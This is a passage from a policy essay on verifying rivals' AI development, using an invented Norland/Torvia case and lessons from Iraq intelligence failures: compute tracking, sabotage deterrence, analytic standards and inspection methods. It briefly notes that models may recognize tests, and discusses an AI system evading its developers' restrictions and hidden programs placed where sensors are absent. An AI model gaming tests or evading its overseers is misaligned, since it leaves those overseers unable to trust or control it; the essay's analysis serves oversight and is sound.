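Test results for AI models go out of date much faster than UNSCOM's findings did. A year after testing ended, Norland's analysts would have good information only about models that Torvia had probably replaced, and they would have to assume a rate of improvement since then. Norland could at least measure how fast Torvia's public models were improving, whereas British analysts had no measurements behind the rate they assumed for Iraqi chemical production.

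Norland could therefore reasonably raise its estimate of Torvia's ability every few months, even without secret intelligence. The danger is that readers used to these increases might not notice when analysts added a secret program to the estimate.

The dual-use problem is also worse for AI. The Energy Department's analysts could compare the diameter and alloy of Iraq's aluminum tubes with those of a known rocket. But the same chip can train a chatbot or a model that plans cyberattacks, so measuring the chip wouldn't show which one it was used for. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe similarly argue that nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and visible infrastructure, while civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. To tell them apart,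 inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets.

Research on better training methods is harder still to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations used in them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. He suggests that intelligence agencies could look for secret AI projects much as they have looked for secret weapons programs, though he thinks AI research would be harder to detect. His source for the agencies' methods is Butler's review, much of which describes how those methods failed in Iraq.

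Even if Torvia readmitted the testers, that might not settle the matter, just as the inspectors' return to Iraq did not. If the model behaved well, a skeptic in Norland could say that it had recognized the test, and could cite real research showing that models often do. He could also say that Torvia had withheld a better model. Both objections would be more plausible than the claim that Iraq's scientists were impostors.

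### Where it is better

The largest models still need equipment that is hard to hide. One H100 uses about as much power as an average American home, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much as a small city. Few companies make such chips, so even a classified government program would probably have bought them through traceable channels.

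*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings that house only 15 percent. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better, but smaller hidden sites would be much harder to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that a reactor the size of those on some aircraft carriers could power 100,000 chips in secret, and that methods for finding underground construction may not show whether the site is a data center.

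*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that financial and purchasing records are particularly good for uncovering secret training spread over many sites. That may be true, but American agencies knew exactly which tubes Iraq wanted to buy and were still wrong about what the tubes were for.

People and products also cross borders much more freely in AI than they did in Iraq's weapons programs. Researchers change employers, companies sell access to their models, and Chinese developers let anyone download many of theirs. Spying is probably easier too. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes security at most AI labs as so lax that well-resourced states can obtain their information. Arnold thinks American labs are easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones. If so, the United States may be more likely than China to have to guess what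 the other country's labs are doing.

Surprises still happen despite all this information. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which cost much less to develop than leading American models, and senior American officials said they had not expected it. But according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), later analysis suggested that extending existing trends would have predicted R1's performance, and outsiders still dispute what it cost. The officials' surprise was therefore poor evidence that China had been hiding anything.

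The biggest difference from Iraq is that AI labs do have stronger models than they have released. An analyst who assumed that Torvia's best model was better than any it had shown would nearly always be right. Each new release would seem to confirm his judgment, so he might come to trust it too much when he inferred something more specific, such as a plan to attack.

### What would Torvia be hiding?

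"Torvia has a hidden AI program" could mean that it has a more capable model than it has shown, that it is using a model for something dangerous, or that it has lost control of one. Chips and electricity are fairly good evidence of capability but almost no evidence of use, because a model that could plan a cyberattack may be used only to write accounting software. Norland would need other evidence of use, such as military units training with the model or a record of whom it had been used to attack.

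Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that Torvia has a stronger model than it has shown, and a 30 percent chance that, if it does, it is using the model to prepare attacks. The chance that both are true is 27 percent. A summary that mentioned only a "hidden AI program" could leave a reader 90 percent sure that Torvia is preparing attacks. Many American analysts blurred a similar distinction between what the aluminum tubes could be used for and what Iraq wanted them for.

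Loss of control is different from a hidden weapon because Torvia's government might not know about it. An AI system could be evading its developers' restrictions while officials sincerely told Norland that everything was fine. Norland could therefore learn little from their denial, and just as little from their secrecy, since they would keep a well-behaved model secret too. If Norland had real evidence that a model was escaping control, it would have good reason to tell Torvia, because both countries would be in danger. It would have much less reason to share evidence of a hidden weapon.

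### Sabotage on a false alarm

A false inference about AI could lead to an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no major power would let a rival dominate it with superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in nearly every field. A threatened power would sabotage the rival's project first, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centers. The three hope to turn this threat into a form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

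*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that such a standoff stays stable only if states have high visibility into their rivals' AI projects, and ending joint tests would reduce that visibility. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that the strategy does not precisely define the point at which states would attack, although Hendrycks has since given the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research.

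Norland suspects Torvia of this. Hendrycks expects such research to take months and rivals to be able to detect it. But from outside, a data center running AI researchers would look much like one serving customers. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that even if development happened in the open, a rival might be unable to judge how dangerous the AI was. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, finds it hard to imagine intelligence on a rival's progress reliable enough to justify starting a war. He and two colleagues at RAND warned that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

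Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could make states escalate too early or by mistake. They reply that the race for superintelligence creates this danger with or without their proposal, which includes verification and a series of milder steps before serious sabotage. This is a fair reply, since states could attack each other's data centers even if nobody had proposed MAIM.

A country that someone is threatening to sabotage has good reason to harden its data centers, even if it has no plan to dominate anyone. It also has good reason to refuse inspections that might help an attacker choose targets, as Iran's leaders may fear. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore go too far when they write that if a rival hardened its AI project against attack and ignored both milder sabotage and demands for transparency, other states would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions."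 Mazarr recommends that the United States hide, disperse and harden parts of its own AI infrastructure so that nobody is tempted to strike it. If Washington took his advice, Beijing could see that as ample confirmation of belligerent American intentions.

Preventive sabotage of AI has been compared to American action against Iran's nuclear program. The comparison is useful, but it also shows that an attack can leave inspectors knowing less. Since the bombing, the IAEA has been unable to say where Iran's enriched uranium is. If Norland bombed Torvia's data centers, Torvia would probably rebuild them somewhere harder to see.

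Norland might also have destroyed a cloud computing service. Torvia could retaliate, perhaps against Norland's own data centers, and the conflict might escalate further. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

Some researchers, including Burdette and Demelash in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, think a preventive war over AI is unlikely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says it is hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But it adds that states might take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state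 might attack over a rival's "real or imagined progress," since its leaders can act only on what they believe.

A false alarm seems more likely to make Norland careless than to make it attack. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, several Manhattan Project scientists later thought wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven much of the project's haste. The project accepted a small risk that its first test would ignite the atmosphere. Norland could likewise skip safety tests to beat a program that didn't exist. Torvia might notice the rush and start the kind of program Norland had wrongly suspected.

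### Missing a real program

The opposite error, missing a program that exists, could be worse. Arnold imagines American spies failing to detect a powerful new kind of model, so that China reaches superintelligence first and becomes too strong for anyone to resist. James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI could give any country that much power, because even very advanced AI is unlikely to let one country reliably destroy another's well-protected nuclear forces. A country that fell behind could therefore still deter an invasion. If he is right, missing a rival's program would do harm, but the country could survive it. He worries more that AI could help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

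His argument is less reassuring about loss of control, because nuclear deterrence protects a country from other governments but may not protect it from an AI system that no government controls. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that policymakers, who have no experience or concrete evidence of superintelligence, will probably dismiss it as science fiction. That would make them less likely to start a preventive war, but also slower to notice a real danger.

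Intelligence agencies could also overcorrect for their mistake about Iraq, as they seem to have done after 1991. An agency determined never again to imagine a weapons program might dismiss every sign of a secret AI project as ordinary business, and its analysts would be as hard to persuade as those who explained away every empty building in Iraq.

How sure Norland should be before it attacks depends on how bad each error would be. Suppose sabotage would work, and Torvia's retaliation would do the same damage whether or not the program was real. If missing a real program would be twice as bad as the retaliation, an attack makes sense only when the chance of a program is above 50 percent, and it would matter a great deal which of the two analysts Norland's leaders believed. If missing it would be ten times as bad, the threshold would fall to 10 percent, and both analysts' estimates are well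 above that.

Something similar may have happened with Iraq. The Carnegie Endowment wrote that most officials and experts already believed before 2002 that Iraq probably had hidden chemical or biological weapons. It argued that the debate that began that year was about whether the threat was severe enough to justify a war. Norland's leaders could likewise decide that an attack was justified without any new intelligence. If they came to believe that missing a secret program would be ten times as bad as retaliation, the 20 percent suspicion they had on the day the testers left would already be enough for an attack.

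## What would keep silence from being read as proof?

Norland's two analysts looked at the same five signs, but one was 80 percent sure of a secret program and the other 31 percent. They would have had less to argue about if, on the day the testers left, each had written down what they expected to see if Torvia had no such program. Both would probably have listed more chips and more electricity, so neither could later have treated those signs as strong evidence of one.

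Analysts can adopt habits like this at any time, and American agencies adopted several after Iraq. But better reasoning doesn't produce new information. A government that relies on testers also has to prepare for them to lose access while they still have it.

### Predictions on paper

The Wilson Center's *The WMD Commission Report* says analysts never asked what Iraq would look like if Saddam had no weapons programs. If they had, they might have realized that more frequent surveillance would produce more sightings of suspicious trucks even in an Iraq without weapons.

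Writing predictions down also makes an arithmetic mistake easier to catch. Before a search, an analyst's estimate should equal the average of what she would believe after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. In the invented example of Iraq with inspectors present, she starts out 80 percent sure. There is a 57 percent chance that she receives a report of weapons work, which would raise her estimate to 98 percent, and a 43 percent chance that she hears nothing, which would lower it to 56. The weighted average is 80. So if a report would raise her estimate, silence has to lower it, leaving aside any change in Iraq during the year. If she has written that both a report and silence would raise it, a colleague can point out the error before any evidence comes in.

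She can still make the exercise useless by making her predictions so vague that any evidence fits them. It helps to have collectors look for facts that would differ between the two cases. Kerr and colleagues found that American agencies had collected surprisingly little on how 20 years of war and ten years of sanctions had affected Iraq, although those effects bore directly on whether it could sustain large weapons programs. Norland's collectors could find out whether Torvia's cloud companies had gained customers, and what the researchers at the state laboratory were working on.

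Such questions would reduce the doubt but not remove it. Kerr and colleagues also warn that nobody can convincingly show that dangerous activity is absent in a country with a secretive and devious government.

### Someone to argue the other side

*Analysis*, a chapter of the WMD Commission's 2005 report, describes analysts who cited evidence for one conclusion without noticing that it also supported the opposite one. The commission found that analysts' most damaging weakness was failing to admit when they had too little information for any defensible judgment.

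The commission wanted analysts to generate alternative hypotheses routinely. It also wanted the Director of National Intelligence, a post Congress had created in 2004, to assign people to argue against the prevailing view. It advised making these assignments case by case, because colleagues would eventually stop listening to an office that only dissented, and the office would develop its own biases.

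Kerr and colleagues doubt that even a proper look at the assumptions would have changed the Iraq estimates, because analysts had held those judgments so long and so firmly. The dispute over the aluminum tubes supports them, since the Energy Department argued against the CIA's view for well over a year, with better evidence, and did not persuade it. But nobody argued against the prevailing view on chemical weapons. A team told to look for an innocent explanation for the missing mustard shells could have started with UNSCOM's own accounts of bombed depots and missing paperwork. Analysts might still have concluded that Iraq probably had some old shells, but they would have had good reason to be less confident.

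The commission's ideas about sources were more mechanical and probably easier to carry out. It wanted every paper to cite the reports behind its claims, and an electronic system to flag a withdrawn report in every paper that relied on it. Lawyers had used similar systems for decades. The DIA had declared one exile's information partly fabricated, and such a flag might have kept it out of the October 2002 estimate and Powell's speech. It would not have kept out Curveball's reports, because the CIA did not withdraw them until 2004.

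### Likelihood and confidence

Two doctors may both put a patient's chance of having a disease at 60 percent, one after a full set of tests and the other after a phone call. The first has much more reason to be confident in that figure. When inspectors left Iraq, analysts had little immediate reason to change their estimate of how likely hidden weapons were, but good reason to become less confident in it.

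American analysts now have to explain their uncertainty. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued a directive on analytic standards in 2007 and revised it in 2015. ODNI's *Objectivity* lists the standards, which include describing the quality of sources, separating information from assumptions, considering alternatives and explaining why a judgment has changed. A later amendment to ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysts to train in these standards every year.

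The rule about confidence has not worked well. According to a National Intelligence University paper, NIU (2024), based on information up to April 2019, the 2007 directive required analysts to give a level of confidence but did not define the levels. Agencies then set different criteria. All of them looked mainly at the quality of sources, but some also considered the assumptions in an argument or the potential for deception. Senior readers complained that they could not tell what the levels meant, and new guidance in 2013 and 2015 did not end the confusion. In many papers, analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default, which gives readers very little information.

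Likelihood and confidence are also harder to separate than the rule suggests. NIU gives the example of an analyst who writes that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow, but has low confidence in this judgment. That makes no sense, because an analyst with such poor information should not be almost certain.

### The 2007 estimate on Iran

The new procedures had an early test in November 2007, when the agencies completed an estimate on Iran's nuclear program. In its declassified key judgments, ODNI's *Iran* (2007), they said they did not assume Iran intended to acquire nuclear weapons. They also cautioned that some assessments built on earlier judgments, the problem the Senate committee had called layering. The heads of the main collecting agencies had to write assessments of the sources behind the critical judgments.

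In 2005 the agencies had been highly confident that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In 2007 they judged with high confidence that it had halted its weapons program in the fall of 2003. They had only moderate confidence that it had not restarted the program by mid-2007, and wrote that they did not know whether it intended to build a bomb.

According to *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013), a nearly final draft of the estimate on Iran in early June 2007 essentially repeated the 2005 judgment. Then significant new intelligence came in, and the team delayed the estimate to reexamine everything. The team checked whether Iran might have planted the new information and added an annex of alternative hypotheses about what it could mean. A separate staff reviewed the draft. The finished estimate ran to 140 pages with 1,500 source notes, and senior officials were still repeating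 its main conclusion in early 2012.

This is encouraging, but one estimate that held up can't show that the reforms were the reason. The June draft gives reason to doubt it, because the agencies had been introducing the new procedures for more than a year by then and were still about to repeat their old judgment, almost four years after the halt. New intelligence changed their minds, and the procedures seem to have helped them handle it carefully.

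They were also right not to give too much weight to silence. The agencies had needed four years to notice the halt, so critics asked how soon they would notice a restart. The National Intelligence Council itself was not sure it would notice quickly.

The agencies wrote the key judgments for officials who knew the subject, but President Bush decided to release them to the public. A footnote explained that "nuclear weapons program" did not include Iran's declared uranium enrichment, which was the target of UN sanctions and would largely determine how soon Iran could have a bomb. Readers overlooked the footnote in the uproar over the opening sentence. Iran's president declared a great victory, and Bush thought support for new sanctions had faded. Many readers came away too reassured, whereas the key judgments of 2002 had left readers too sure of a danger. Treverton advises agencies to assume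 that their key judgments will become public and to include enough context for outsiders.

### Sources that need no permission

American agencies failed to build their own sources on Iraq while UNSCOM was there. For AI, a government could start with satellites, which it can use without anyone's consent. A data center that uses 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, usually needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. In a test described in *How to Catch a GPU*, a classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. A cluster of 100 chips fits in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

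A government can make a site harder to find by trying to hide it, and *How to Catch a GPU* does not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Some people have suggested that states could put data centers underwater, but *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls it unclear whether anyone could do this on the scale needed to train leading models.

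Satellite images would be more useful if analysts had compared them with what was known to be happening inside the sites before the testers left. Norland could ask the operators of known sites what they were running, then check whether a site that trains models looks different in the images from one that serves customers. If it doesn't, Norland's analysts would know before a crisis not to infer much from them. American agencies could have done this in Iraq before 1998 by recording how much traffic was normal at a vaccine institute or a barracks while inspectors could still go inside.

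Chip purchases also leave records. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only three firms make the high-speed memory they need. These companies would keep producing records after Torvia sent the testers home, and the records would put an upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. *How to Catch a GPU* gives a very loose worldwide limit, with about a million existing chips not traced to any owner.

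### Records from inside the data center

Satellites and sales records can't show what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check this. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that tap the cables between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews and spying.

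Under one approach, a developer would keep records of each large training run, including the code, the data and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would rerun parts of the training on a computer both sides trust and check that the results match. They would also use power meters to estimate the site's total computing. If the meter readings implied 100 units of computing and the declared work accounted for only 70, the developer would have to explain the other 30.

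This test carries a danger similar to that of UNSCOM's material balance. Baker and colleagues point out that an honest developer might fail it because its chips may run less efficiently than the inspectors assume. Those 30 units would then be "unaccounted for" although nobody had used them. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help the developer reach the assumed efficiency, or base their estimate on what is achievable in practice. It would also help to agree beforehand how large a gap is normal.

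Torvia could disconnect all this equipment on the day it expelled the testers, just as North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras. If both sides had stored sealed copies of the older records, returning testers could still use them to establish what Torvia had been doing up to a known date, and start from there.

Test results can serve the same purpose if testers keep the exact questions and settings, so that they can repeat a test on a later model. They could also keep a cryptographic hash of each model, which is a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file does. The developer would keep the model itself, and returning testers could use the hash to confirm that it was the one they had examined. They could then run newer tests on the old model to see what had really changed. But they would have no hashes for models made while they were away, so Torvia could choose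 which of those to show them.

### Secrecy, cost and unfinished technology

A developer's models and training methods are its most valuable secrets, and few companies would let a rival's inspectors copy them. Some AI chips have a feature called Confidential Computing, which is meant to run an agreed program on encrypted data and release only the result. Britain's AISI has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology group. Baker and colleagues expect skilled attackers could break the current versions.

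Data center locations are sensitive too, because an attacker could use a list of them to choose targets. Baker and colleagues answer that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. That is a fair precedent, but those two countries had a settled fear of retaliation that Norland and Torvia may not share.

Much of the equipment does not exist yet. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device to record an AI cluster's traffic for later checking, but gives only a schematic design. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) is further along. It reports measurements of the electric current of an Nvidia H200 chip during training and other tasks, including training hidden inside work declared as serving customers. Measurements on a single chip are a useful start, but a real site would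 have thousands of chips and an owner who might try to fool the sensors. Baker and colleagues think it will probably remain possible to evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

Ordinary inspections could begin now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as deployable, but notes that they take a lot of labor and can't monitor a site continuously.

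*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the more basic objection that AI has no physical measurement that would reveal a harmful system in advance. Inspectors under a 1987 treaty, by comparison, used neutron measurements to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. The objection seems right about what a model might do, so power meters can't replace tests of the model. They can still help show whether a site did more training than its owner declared.

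People may be the most practical source for now. Large AI projects involve hundreds of employees, and secret data centers also need builders and suppliers. Baker and colleagues suggest that relevant employees regularly visit an office that the other side has secured, all for the same length of time, so that their employer can't tell who reported something. Torvia could end the visits, but Norland might keep some of the contacts. Rewards for reporting would attract liars, so Baker and colleagues would pay only for claims that someone else can confirm, which would have ruled out Curveball's.

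### When partial monitoring reassures too much

A government that avoids reading silence as guilt can make the opposite mistake of reading it as innocence. *How to Catch a GPU* warns that if inspectors can't find hidden sites, they will monitor only the computing power that its owners choose to show them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Norland thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a secret program. Its sensors cover 80 percent of Torvia's chips and would catch a program running on those chips 95 percent of the time, with no false alarms. If Torvia would run any secret program on randomly chosen chips, a year of silence should lower Norland's estimate from 20 percent to about 6 percent. But Torvia knows where the sensors are. If there is a 90 percent chance that it would run the program on the chips without sensors, the same silence should lower the estimate only to about 18 percent.

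So the percentage of chips with sensors can be a very misleading measure of how much Norland has learned. The 20 percent without sensors matter most, and Norland should focus its satellites and spies on them.

### Leaving on agreed terms

Agreements can also make the end of access easier to interpret. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a country that withdraws to give three months' notice and to state the extraordinary events behind its decision. A testing agreement could require the same notice and explanation, along with a last round of tests and a sealed copy of the records.

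A determined government could ignore all this. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003, after it had already expelled the inspectors. But analysts can still learn from whether a country gives notice and allows a last set of measurements or expels inspectors overnight. A stated reason also gives them something to check. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from British testers, a short notice that the White House had requested this would have made most other suspicions much less plausible. Governments will not always want such requests made public, so the notice might have to go to the testers in confidence.

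The parties should also settle what a refusal means. Baker and colleagues mention that a country that fails to cooperate could be presumed to have broken the agreement's main rules, or its refusal could count as a violation of procedure. Iraq is a strong reason to treat a refusal as a procedural violation unless other evidence turns up. Norland could still respond firmly, for instance by restricting chip exports, without claiming to know what Torvia was hiding.

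Baker and colleagues list increasingly harsh responses to ambiguous findings. Inspectors could ask for clarification, investigate a particular site, demand closer monitoring or a temporary shutdown of some chips, and only then impose partial penalties. A country that had ended access could return by following the same steps in reverse. Torvia might first hand over its sealed records, then readmit testers to one site, and regain some of its chip imports at each step.

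Norland would have to say in advance which results would close a question. Saddam came to believe that nothing Iraq disclosed would end sanctions, and UNMOVIC's list of unresolved issues did not get shorter after months of inspections. If Norland and Torvia had agreed that, say, six months of matching power and training records would settle the question of the extra chips, Torvia would have a reason to produce the records, and Norland's analysts would have to lower their estimate when it did.
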